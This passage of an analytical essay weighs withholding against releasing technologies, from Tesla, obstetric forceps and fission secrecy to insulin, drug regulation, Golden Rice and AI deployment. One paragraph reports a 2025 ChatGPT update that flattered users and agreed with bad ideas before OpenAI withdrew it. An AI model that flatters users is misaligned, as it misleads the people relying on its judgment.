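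It is harder to say how much his concession sped up the spread of alternating current. In 1888 Westinghouse had expected to pass the royalty on to his customers, so $2.50 per horsepower probably did not keep the motor off the market. The wrong frequency and the lenders' impatience were bigger obstacles, and the concession helped only with the lenders. European engineers were building similar motors anyway. But Westinghouse controlled the patents in the United States, and if his company had failed, its creditors might have held them unused for years. Tesla may well have spared American users some of that delay.

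Tesla had already gone back to New York in 1889 to work on high-frequency currents, leaving the motor with a company that had the staff and factories to develop it. When the terms of the sale threatened to stop the motor's development, he changed them. This is about the best way for an inventor to move on to something more important, and it is a pity that he did not do the same with the telegraph.

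### The secret weapon and free energy

In 1934 Tesla announced a "death beam" that could bring down 10,000 enemy aircraft and make war impossible. It was meant to accelerate tiny particles by electrical repulsion and fire them at the target, but nothing usable came of it. He never fully disclosed how it would work, but he was trying to sell it, not holding it back for the good of humanity. According to Smithsonian magazine, he appealed without success to Morgan's son and to British prime minister Neville Chamberlain, and the Soviet Union gave him $25,000 for the work in 1939.

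When Tesla died in January 1943, the US government's Office of Alien Property took charge of his papers, partly because officials had heard that he had a death ray. John G. Trump, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the papers and concluded that Tesla's work of at least the previous fifteen years was mainly speculative and promotional, and contained no new and workable methods. The weapon almost certainly did not exist, so Tesla's secrecy about it harmed nobody, though keeping a real one secret through the late 1930s would have been a terrible decision. The case also shows that an inventor's claim to be withholding something is poor evidence that he has it.

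Morgan stopped funding Wardenclyffe after it outgrew its budget, but Tesla was free to find other investors. He did find one, whose money went to old debts. Some of Tesla's admirers nevertheless believe that Morgan and other powerful men suppressed his inventions, and in one version Wardenclyffe would have given the world free energy. The plant was designed to run on a coal-fired generator, and by 1905 Tesla could not afford a carload of coal. He was proposing a new way to deliver power, but somebody would still have had to generate it. In a lecture in the early 1890s, he did predict that machines would one day draw energy from any point in the universe, but he had no such machine for anyone to suppress. The hotel had the tower destroyed for scrap, although newspapers reported that the government had done it to keep the tower from foreign agents.

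### Edison and Tesla compared

Edison succeeded when he left the phonograph for the electric light, but Tesla failed when he passed over wireless telegraphy for wireless power. They were about equally confident beforehand. Edison announced his success more than a year before he had a good lamp, and Tesla promised Morgan a transatlantic station within a year. An observer could not have predicted from their confidence which of them would succeed.

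The evidence behind their plans was a better guide. Edison calculated the losses in the wires using physics that other engineers accepted, and he could test a lamp by switching it on and waiting. Tesla's plan depended on a theory of the earth that few experts shared, and he proposed to test it by building the full-sized plant. Anyone who asks others to wait while he works on a more important problem should be able to show some intermediate result, and Tesla could not show one beyond a mile or so.

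Both men also let down people who had paid for the lesser technology. Bell's laboratory delivered it in Edison's case and Marconi did in Tesla's, but neither Edison nor Tesla arranged this. Rivals spared the public a longer wait because they were already working on the problem or soon took it up, and no patent stopped them.

Two cases are enough to disprove a sweeping rule. Cheap power everywhere would have been worth far more than another telegraph, but Tesla's work on it produced nothing, so the importance of a problem does not by itself justify neglecting something else. Edison's case shows that dropping a promising invention can be right, or at least harmless.

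The Edison and Tesla cases are weak evidence of how often a rival will turn up. Historians mostly notice a neglected invention because somebody later completed it. When an inventor drops a good idea and nobody else pursues it, there may be no record of the loss, so famous cases will make it seem that others finish abandoned inventions more often than they do. Counts of how often several people independently make the same invention are better evidence. Neither case can show the harm of withholding a finished invention, because neither the phonograph nor the wireless telegraph was ready for release.

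## Other inventors who kept a technology back or gave it away

The family that invented the obstetric forceps kept the finished invention secret for more than a century, so the forceps are a better test than Edison's phonograph or Tesla's telegraph of the harm that withholding can do.

### Two inventions kept back for money

Obstetric forceps are a pair of curved blades that fit round a baby's head, used to pull out a living child when labour is obstructed. Peter Chamberlen the Elder, a barber-surgeon who died in 1631, probably invented them. Other surgeons used hooks in such cases, usually to remove a dead child and save the mother, so many families put off sending for a surgeon.

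The Chamberlens charged for deliveries and did not sell their forceps. According to *Childbirth's hidden revolution* (Banoub, Hill and Bonello, 2025), they arrived with a large carved box, shut the relatives out, blindfolded the patient and worked under a blanket while assistants rang bells. Case Western Reserve University's *Mystery Instruments* warns that such stories are prone to embellishment. But the family must have hidden the forceps somehow, because a good metalworker who had seen a pair could probably have made another.

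Hugh Chamberlen, the inventor's great-nephew, explained the secrecy in the preface to his translation of a French textbook, Mauriceau's *The Diseases of Women with Child, And in Child-bed*, which first appeared in 1672. He wrote that he could not "esteem it my own to dispose of" because his father and two brothers practised the same method. He also condemned other practitioners' hooks, which he said endangered or destroyed the mother, the child or both. He therefore knew that keeping the secret left women in danger when his family did not attend them, and four men could attend only a few.

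The Chamberlens were willing to sell their secret. Hugh tried to sell it in Paris in 1670, but Mauriceau tested him with a patient whose pelvis was badly deformed. Hugh fatally ruptured her uterus and went home without a sale, as Phillips recounts in *Men-Midwives of the past*. In the 1680s the family also failed to get an English patent, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* describes a draft petition in which Hugh's father hinted that he would disclose the method if the House of Commons paid him. Parliament never bought it.

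Hugh finally found buyers in the Dutch Republic. The historian Adrian Wilson writes that he sold the forceps and the vectis, a related single-bladed instrument, to a group of surgeons in about 1694, and that they and their successors went on selling the secret privately until about 1750. Banoub and colleagues say he cheated the surgeons by selling them only one blade. In England, Giffard (1734) recorded a forceps delivery from 1726 in *Cases in midwifry*, and Chapman (1733) published the first account of the forceps in *An essay on the improvement of midwifery*, 102 years after the inventor's death. Nobody is sure how the instruments reached these men. Wilson writes that only one of the early users claimed to have invented his own, and the rest concealed where theirs came from.

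The secrecy harmed women in obstructed labour and their children, but nobody can say how many of them forceps would have saved. Even after the 1730s, surgeons took time to adopt forceps and had to learn to use them. Ezekwem's review of *The Making of Man-Midwifery* describes how surgeons practised on poor women in the new lying-in hospitals. Jenkins (2019) cites a remark attributed to the anatomist William Hunter that where such instruments save one, "they murder twenty". Clumsy surgeons would have done harm with forceps in 1650 too, but the alternative was often a hook, and a century of open practice would have taught surgeons a good deal.

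AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, held back magnetic recording tape to protect its main business. In early 1935, Clarence Hickman, an engineer at the company's research arm, Bell Laboratories, had a six-foot machine in his office that answered the telephone and recorded messages on tape, according to Communications of the ACM. Management soon ordered the laboratory to stop work on the technology, fearing that people would stop trusting the telephone if somebody might be recording them. Businessmen might worry that a recorded conversation could undo a written contract, and by one internal estimate about two-thirds of calls were obscene, indecent or ethically dubious. The American Telegraphone Company, which had failed to sell its own recorder, estimated the feared loss at up to a third of AT&T's business, Smithsonian Magazine reports.

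The historian Mark Clark uncovered the story in the 1990s, when he found Hickman's notebook in the Bell archives. He wrote that AT&T "actively discouraged its development and use by others", as quoted in Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*. Recording History's *AT&T's Response* says that AT&T and its federal regulator forbade the use of other companies' answering machines for some years. It also says that Bell Laboratories eventually found a small market for its tape recorders, so the suppression was not total.

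The ban probably did more harm than the secrecy, because other engineers were working on tape anyway. The German company AEG showed its Magnetophon tape recorder in Berlin in August 1935, according to the Computer History Museum's *1935*. It sounded better and cost much less than machines that used steel tape, like Hickman's. After the war, an American engineer, Jack Mullin, brought the Magnetophon to the United States and demonstrated it to engineers there, according to the Audio Engineering Society (AES).

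Americans therefore waited about ten years longer than Germans for tape. Secrecy was not the only cause, since Clark (1993) also blamed social and economic factors for the slow growth of magnetic recording. The delay especially affected American broadcasters and musicians, who had to use discs instead. According to Invention & Technology, AT&T's own customers waited until 1951 for an answering machine, which used phonograph turntables. Communications of the ACM connects Hickman's suppressed work with the absence of answering machines from American homes until the 1980s. By then tape had been on sale for over thirty years, so keeping his work secret cannot explain most of that wait.

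### Two attempts to prevent harm

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep research on nuclear fission away from Hitler's government. In January 1939 he learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used letters, cables and interviews to piece together what Szilard did next.

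On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was likely to look for those neutrons. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if the neutrons turned out to exist. By Weart's account, Szilard wrote more vaguely that perhaps somebody should take steps to prevent publication, and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on any. Eight weeks passed without a cable, and during that time Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

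The cable went out on 31 March. By then Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had reluctantly agreed to hold back his results, although his first response to the idea had been "Nuts!" Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to the journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support.

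The French refused within about a week. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the team feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke the pact. They doubted the plan would hold because, as far as they knew, its promoters were two refugees. They also believed that the important facts were already leaking in America, partly because of a mistaken news release. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Columbia had held its papers back for about a month.

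Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, counts Fermi among the plan's promoters and Joliot as the man who refused. Weart's evidence is more favorable to Joliot. Fermi wrote to him two days after Szilard did and did not mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect Fermi to publish first.

A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded in 1940. Szilard withheld his own paper on how a reactor might work. Columbia asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists later made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. In the summer of 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to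 send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee kept back the sensitive ones, and he told authors that he expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. War had already stopped publication in Britain, France and Germany, so American physicists had less reason to fear losing credit to physicists there.

Withholding results hurt young physicists, who needed publications to make a name, and Szilard suggested compensating them with extra salary. The public lost little at first, since nobody had yet built a reactor. Weart claims only that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and the evidence hardly supports a stronger claim.

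The mathematician Norbert Wiener acted alone when he refused to give a scientist at an aircraft company a paper on controlled missiles that Wiener had written for the government during the war. In his open letter of refusal, *A Scientist Rebels*, published in the *Atlantic Monthly*, Wiener (1947) argued that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect anyone at home. He called his refusal a protest "pro forma", admitting that the scientist could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort and telling him to ask the government agency that owned it.

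If Wiener's aim was to slow missile development, premise 2 fails, because his refusal caused almost no delay. It inconvenienced only one engineer, who had to write another letter. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in an American socialist weekly, called the refusal honourable but of limited utility. The refusal did prompt discussion of scientists' responsibility, but Wiener could have published the same argument without refusing anybody. He was also wrong about the uses of the technology, since within a decade the US Army was installing guided missiles around American cities to shoot down bombers.

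### Two quick releases

On 23 January 1922 doctors in Toronto gave a dying diabetic, Leonard Thompson, an injection of insulin that restored his strength. The researchers wanted to treat others at once, but they could not make enough. James Collip, the team's biochemist, tried making large batches, but they had no effect, and then his original method stopped working too. The shortage lasted from about the start of March to mid-May, according to the University of Toronto's *Resurrections in Toronto*, and one patient died when the supply ran out.

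The university then gave the American drug company Eli Lilly a one-year exclusive licence in the United States, and in return Lilly agreed to share everything it learned about production. By early July Lilly was shipping potent insulin to Toronto, but doctors still had to ration it. On 10 July Frederick Banting, one of the discoverers, turned away Elizabeth Hughes, the 14-year-old daughter of the US Secretary of State. He accepted her in August, when she weighed 45 pounds, and she recovered. By the end of 1923 patients could get insulin across North America and in much of Europe. This took nearly two years almost entirely because insulin was hard to make.

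Banting, Collip and Charles Best sold their patent rights to the university for a dollar each. Banoub and colleagues fairly contrast their generosity with the Chamberlens' greed, but the university still restricted who could make insulin. Cassier and Sinding (2008), in *Patenting in the public interest*, describe how it used the patents. It refused licences to applicants without enough equipment or experience. It also checked manufacturers' staff and factories, tested samples from their batches, controlled their prices and approved their advertising.

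The patents also prevented a monopoly. In September 1922 Lilly applied for a broad American patent on its improved process and the resulting insulin. The university's adviser thought this patent would give Lilly sole control of American production. After months of argument Lilly handed over the application, and all licensees agreed to pool their later patents. The university also refused to extend Lilly's exclusive year. If the discoverers had published their method without patenting it, Lilly might well have owned the improved version.

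On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that a trial involving 1.8 million children had shown Jonas Salk's polio vaccine to be safe and effective, and the US government licensed it the same day. When Salk was asked on television who owned the patent, he replied, "Could you patent the sun?" But lawyers for the charity that funded him had looked into a patent and doubted that they could get one.

Salk made his vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde, so a batch was safe only if no live virus survived. During the trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government each tested the batches, but after licensing the government relied mainly on the manufacturers' own test records. Cutter Laboratories, a California company, had trouble killing all the virus and sold batches that still contained some. Reports of paralysed children arrived within two weeks. Cutter withdrew its vaccine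 on 27 April, and in early May the government suspended the whole programme to check the other manufacturers. The faulty batches caused about 40,000 mostly mild infections, paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Some of the victims were unvaccinated and caught the virus from a vaccinated child.

Canada kept vaccinating that spring without a similar disaster. Connaught Laboratories, which had made insulin for Toronto, produced the Canadian vaccine, and both Connaught and a government laboratory tested each batch. Prompt release was therefore not the main mistake in the United States. The country had about 38,000 cases of polio in 1954 and about 5,500 in 1957, so holding the vaccine back for a year would probably have hurt far more people than Cutter did. A few weeks of extra testing in April, before the summer polio season, would have done much less harm than a year's delay.

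### Why some secrets lasted

| Technology | Reason | Length of delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric forceps | The family's income | More than 100 years | Leaked through private sales; mothers and children bore the cost |
| Bell Laboratories' tape recorder | Fear of losing telephone business | About 10 years in the United States, none in Germany | German machines arrived after the war |
| Fission research | Fear of a German bomb | About a month in 1939; much longer from 1940 | The first attempt collapsed; the second may have misled German scientists |
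| Wiener's missile paper | Fear of attacks on civilians | Almost none | The paper remained available elsewhere |
| Insulin | Not kept back; hard to produce | Nearly 2 years from first success to wide supply | Saved lives, with tested batches and controlled prices |
| Salk vaccine | Not kept back | Hours after the trial results | Polio fell sharply, but Cutter's batches killed ten people |

Secrecy lasted where others could not easily copy the technology, and that had little to do with how complicated it was. Forceps are simple, but for decades no other surgeon got a proper look at them. Detecting fission neutrons took rare skill and a powerful radioactive source, but Szilard's attempt at secrecy failed because a second group was also doing it in early 1939. Hickman's recorder was difficult to build, but AEG had a better one within months, and AT&T could delay the technology's use only where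 it controlled the telephone network.

Each of the Chamberlens also had a financial incentive to keep quiet, whereas physicists who did so in 1939 risked losing credit for a discovery to somebody else. People who withhold a technology for the public good will often find secrecy harder to maintain, because they need the cooperation of rivals who gain by breaking it. Breit's scheme reduced this problem by preserving physicists' claims to priority.

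Quick release worked best where somebody controlled quality. Insulin could kill a patient if its strength was wrong, and a badly made polio vaccine could spread the disease. In both cases the danger came from particular batches, so testing each batch removed most of the danger without making patients wait long. Testing protects much less against deliberate misuse, which Szilard and Wiener feared, because a well-made missile is more dangerous than a faulty one.

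### The secrets nobody knows about

These six cases are not a fair sample of withheld technologies, just as Edison's and Tesla's were not of abandoned ones. Historians could only guess at the Chamberlens' secret until 1813, when somebody found the family's instruments in a hidden space in an old Essex house. Hickman's work was almost unknown for sixty years. If the house had burned down, or AT&T had thrown out its old notebooks, we would know much less about these two cases, or nothing at all. Other people presumably hid their secrets better, or died without telling anyone.

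Suppose that 100 inventors each keep a finished invention secret. Rivals reproduce 50 of the inventions within a few years, and the other 50 disappear. Historians learn of 80 percent of the reproduced inventions, because a famous product leads them back to the earlier inventor, but only 10 percent of those that disappeared. They will then know of 45 secret inventions, 40 of which rivals reproduced. Secrecy will seem to have failed 89 percent of the time, when it actually failed half the time.

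This bias makes withholding look both less effective and less harmful than it is. If an inventor destroyed the plans for a terrible weapon and nobody else thought of it, there would be no record of the disaster he prevented. The people a lost invention would have saved never know what they missed, and nobody can name the women who would have lived if Hugh Chamberlen had published in 1672. The harm from a bad release is much easier to see. Investigators could trace Cutter's victims to particular batches, for example.

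Cases like these can show how secrets get out and who suffers in the meantime, but not how often this happens. To find that out, a researcher would need to start with a list made when the inventions were first held back, such as the US government's secrecy orders on patent applications, and follow every invention on it, including the unremarkable ones.

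## What people lose by waiting: the arguments for prompt release

Economists have estimated what people lost while they waited for new medicines and for a new kind of rice. These estimates are the main evidence for releasing a useful technology promptly. Economists could make them because regulators kept better records than earlier practitioners did, whereas nobody counted the women who died while the Chamberlens kept their forceps secret. Defenders of prompt release also argue that people learn to make a technology safe by using it, and that early benefits lead to later ones.

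### People die while they wait

This argument needs only two premises, that the technology would prevent deaths or suffering and that holding it back means people get it later. As with the inventor's device, the harm from delay is the yearly benefit multiplied by the actual delay, so if a drug that would save 4,000 lives a year arrives six months late, 2,000 people die. But it is easy to overstate the yearly benefit. Suppose the 4,000 figure assumes that the drug would save 1 in 50 of the 200,000 people who fall ill each year. If an older treatment already saves 1 in 100, the new drug would save only 2,000 more. If 30 percent of patients would actually get it, the figure falls to 600, and an 80 percent chance that the drug works as hoped lowers it to 480. A six-month delay then means 240 more deaths on average, about an eighth of the first estimate.

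The calculation also leaves out anyone the delay protects. Nobody knows before release which drugs will prove useless or dangerous, and the time spent testing keeps some of those from patients too. Economists have argued for fifty years about how this protection compares with the harm of waiting.

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, the US Congress began requiring companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs worked, as well as that they were safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. He used the earlier figures to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to it. He found little sign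 that the law had kept out ineffective drugs in particular. He estimated that consumers lost as much as they would have from a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

The 1962 law may not explain the whole decline in new drugs, which had started before it passed. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made them more careful even without the law. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The difference suggests that the American rules cut the number roughly in half, a large effect but a good deal smaller than Peltzman's method implies.

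Other critics of the FDA pointed to drugs that were available in Europe but not in the United States. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist who popularised the term "drug lag", cited the beta-blockers, a family of heart drugs. He estimated, in an often repeated figure, that one of them, practolol, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors had prescribed practolol since 1970, but after several years they discovered that it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Other beta-blockers protected the heart without causing this damage, but the FDA did not approve one for survivors of heart attacks until 1981. The delay in approving beta-blockers probably led to many deaths, though it also spared Americans the harm from practolol.

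In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that at most 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. They calculated this upper bound by attributing all the harm from those drugs to the fee law.

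The comparison is less favourable than it looks. Philipson and colleagues estimated a gain of $14 billion to $31 billion and converted it into life-years, rather than counting survivors, and between a third and a half of the money went to drug companies. Patients' share alone is 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, and the low end is only slightly above the upper limit of the harm. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, also found that drugs approved just before an official deadline had more safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. Hiring more reviewers seems a safer way to save time than rushing the existing ones.

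### Golden Rice

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. Scientists inserted two genes that restart production in the grain, and by 1999 they had a prototype called Golden Rice. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half die within a year of losing their sight.

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates what India lost by not having Golden Rice. It measures the loss in disability-adjusted life years, which combine years lost to early death with years of illness, weighted by severity. India loses about 2.3 million of these a year to vitamin A deficiency. Under pessimistic assumptions, Golden Rice would eventually prevent about 204,000 of them a year, or 9 percent.

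Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that the rice could have gone on sale in 2002 and that farmers would have taken it up gradually, and they discounted future health at 3 percent a year. On this basis, introducing the rice in 2002 would have been worth 5.57 million life-years, and introducing it in 2012 would have been worth 4.14 million. The difference is their headline figure of 1.4 million life-years lost. Without discounting, the loss is 2.04 million, or 204,000 a year for ten years. They describe the loss as occurring over the past decade, but much of it would fall later, because farmers who start ten years late are still behind long after they have started.

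Wesseler and Zilberman also infer how large a cost the Indian government must have feared from the rice. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an even chance that the fears will prove baseless, and expects to find out in about ten years. On average, waiting then preserves half the benefit, which discounting reduces to 39 percent. Introducing the rice at once is better unless the feared cost exceeds the other 61 percent, or about $1.7 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman take this as a measure of the opponents' power, since the rice would have cost only about $20 million to introduce. But they inferred the figure from the delay, so it is meaningless if something other than fear held up the rice.

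Glenn Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, think problems with the crop itself delayed Golden Rice. They studied Philippine rice growing for *Disembedding grain* (2016). Stone told Washington University in St. Louis (2016), his employer, that Golden Rice had not succeeded in test plots and that nobody had submitted it to the Philippine regulator. Breeders were struggling to make it yield as much as the rice that farmers already grew. Activists destroyed a small plot in 2013, but it was one of many. Stone and Glover also questioned whether badly undernourished children could convert the beta-carotene into vitamin A, and how much of it would survive storage and cooking.

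Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002, and that regulation had partly caused the slow breeding. Regulators approve a single insertion of the genes, so breeders have to cross that one plant into each local variety. With lighter rules, they could have inserted the genes into many varieties at once and kept whichever did best.

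That is a good reply to the claim that breeding alone caused the delay, but it does not justify counting the loss from 2002. The weakest forms of the rice contain 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram and the strongest about 35, and researchers did not publish a line near the top of that range until 2005. Each year later that the count starts reduces the loss by 204,000 undiscounted life-years. If lighter rules would have made a good rice ready by 2008, the loss from waiting until 2012 is about 800,000 life-years. The opposition was probably responsible for the loss of much less than 1.4 million life-years, though even a quarter of that would be terrible.

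The Philippines later delayed a finished version of the rice. It was the first country to approve Golden Rice, and its regulators issued a permit for commercial production in 2021. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit because scientists disagreed about the risks, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already given the rice positive food safety evaluations. PhilRice, the government institute that helped develop the rice, appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

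The breeders were not to blame for this part of the wait. But Filipino children had less to gain than Indian children, because the Philippines had already cut vitamin A deficiency sharply by other means. Wesseler and Zilberman concede this and based their estimate on India for that reason.

### Use teaches what testing cannot

People who use a technology find faults that its makers missed. If finding those faults makes later versions safer, and the makers cannot find them any other way, holding the technology back for safety partly defeats its purpose. When safety is the priority problem, this is an argument against premise 2, that holding back helps.

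No affordable trial will reliably find a serious harm that affects 1 user in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 people has a 74 percent chance of including no victims, even though the product would harm about a hundred people in a million.

Tests can also mislead for reasons unrelated to size. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's validation, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics. It did much worse in hospitals, where a prediction is useful only if it comes before a doctor suspects sepsis.

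OpenAI has often made this argument for AI models. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company wrote that the best way to handle the difficulties of deployment was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It wanted to release weaker systems first so that nobody would have to get a very powerful one right at the first attempt. It also said gradual release would give the public and governments time to adapt. But it said it would change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example if releases gave too much help to malicious people.

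OpenAI went further in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It wrote that it had once expected human-level AI to arrive at a single moment, and had therefore treated GPT-2, an early language model, with more caution than the model's abilities warranted. It now expected a continuous series of systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left to start a company that meant to release nothing before superintelligence, has also moved somewhat towards gradual release.

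A few weeks later the company had a chance to learn in this way, when it updated the model behind ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off. The company later admitted that it had been wrong to release the update anyway. Users found the fault quickly, but OpenAI could have found it before the release by listening to its own testers.

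The same is true of the sepsis tool. Researchers outside the company found its weakness by checking its predictions against one hospital system's records, and they did not need hundreds of hospitals to install it first. Developers need to release a technology to learn about a harm only when the harm is very rare or depends on how large numbers of people behave.

Those are also the harms that do the most damage before anybody notices. A rough estimate of the price of learning from use is:

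people harmed = people harmed per month × (months to notice + months to stop)

It took days to notice the problem with the flattering chatbot and days to stop it. Doctors took several years to notice the harm from practolol, although stopping was then easy. The worst effects of Edison's fluoroscope took years to develop, and its operators kept using it in the meantime. Anyone who releases a technology early to learn from it should therefore be able to say how a problem would be discovered, and how soon.

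How quickly a holder can stop depends on what it has given away. A company can take just hours to change a model that runs on its own computers. It cannot recall a model with open weights, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because copies stay on other people's machines. Published instructions for making a weapon are just as permanent. By contrast, withdrawing a product protects the next patient, even though it does not restore the sight of a patient already harmed. OpenAI's argument is therefore fairly strong for models that it can change or switch off, but weak for anything it could never take back.

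### Benefits that build on one another

Some technologies help people develop others. If a better microscope leads to a vaccine, and healthier workers then build better microscopes, a year's delay at the start could set back everything that follows. People would then lose much more than one year's use of a microscope.

This argument assumes that later work has to wait for the invention, which is often false. Electrical engineering did not stop when Edison neglected the phonograph, and the recording industry had lost a few years at most by the time wax recording arrived. Withholding an invention can set back a whole economy only if much other work depends on it and nobody can find a way around it.

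The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a nearly limitless version of the argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He points out that stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people with good lives, so some of that energy is wasted for ever each year before such a civilisation spreads through space. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each supported 10 billion people, the population would be 10²³. Dividing that by the number of seconds in a century, about one lifetime, gives more than ten trillion potential lives lost for every second of delay. If computers could simulate people, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

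This looks like an overwhelming argument for hurrying, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Suppose civilisation could use these resources for T years, at a roughly constant rate. Arriving D years late loses a fraction D/T of the total. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains about 1 percent of the total. The two are equal when:

longest worthwhile delay ≈ reduction in risk × T

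Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and the reduction is 0.01, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years. The figure of ten trillion lives a second doesn't affect this result, because it appears on both sides and cancels out. The argument reverses because the future is so long and because the people who might live in it are assumed to count as much as those alive today.

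Someone who holds a person-affecting view that counts only the interests of people who exist now rejects that assumption. She thinks a person who never comes into existence has lost nothing. Bostrom's version also counts the interests of people who will exist in the future. But he notes that different choices usually lead to different people being born, so hardly any future person is better or worse off because of what we choose.

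On this view, extinction is still a disaster, but a much smaller one. If nobody alive today will live to benefit from settling space, sudden extinction takes about 40 years from each living person. Bostrom puts that in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it no longer outweighs everything else. If advanced medicine might let some living people survive for a very long time, both extinction and delay become far worse for them, because they have to stay alive until the medicine arrives. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. If the technology would have saved all of those people, a year's delay is about as bad for existing people as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. Reducing the risk by one point then justifies a delay of up to about 16 months. Bostrom does this calculation much more carefully in his 2026 model.

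Discounting the future has a similar effect. Bostrom says his conclusion survives some discounting, but at a steady rate of 1 percent a year, the whole future is worth about as much as the next hundred years would be without discounting. The longest delay worth accepting to reduce existential risk by one percentage point then falls from 10 million years to about one year.

Bostrom weighs a delay against how much it reduces the risk of extinction, so accepting all of his assumptions does not commit anyone to favoring delay in general. Keeping a better battery off the market does nothing to prevent extinction, so on his view it is pure waste.

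### Release is not use

The benefits of a technology usually begin some time after its release, although all three arguments imply that they begin that day. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter with the same name as their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan list some of the obstacles. Companies have to build products around a new capability, employers have to reorganise work, and both have to deal with regulation.

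Golden Rice faces obstacles of this kind even if the court lets farmers plant it. *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a study in which Stone and Glover surveyed more than 115 farmers in a major rice-growing region of the Philippines. Stone told Newswise that many families whose children lack vitamin A have no land for rice, and that those in the mountains would not plant Golden Rice because breeders had put the genes into lowland varieties. The study found that most commercial farmers would not grow it either. Shoppers also have to want it. *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026), from ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, describes a Philippine study that linked acceptance to good communication and to whether people thought they could easily buy the rice.

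However, a delay can cause as large a loss when adoption is slow as when it is immediate. Suppose that use of a technology grows steadily for ten years after release, until it saves 100,000 life-years a year. Releasing it a year late loses only 5,000 life-years in the first year, because few people would have been using it. But use then stays a year behind until it levels off, so the total loss over eleven years is the full 100,000 life-years, the same as in the simple calculation.

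The loss from delay shrinks in two situations. If something better replaces the technology five years after the original release date, late users never reach the years of heaviest use, and the one-year delay loses 45,000 life-years instead of 100,000. If hospitals need a year to train staff and rewrite their procedures, and can do this before release, a one-year delay loses nothing, because they would not have been ready any sooner. Both situations may well apply to AI models. New models replace old ones within months, and an organisation can do much of its preparation with the model it already has. A hospital may therefore lose very little when a company withholds a model for three months, provided that the hospital knows what is coming.

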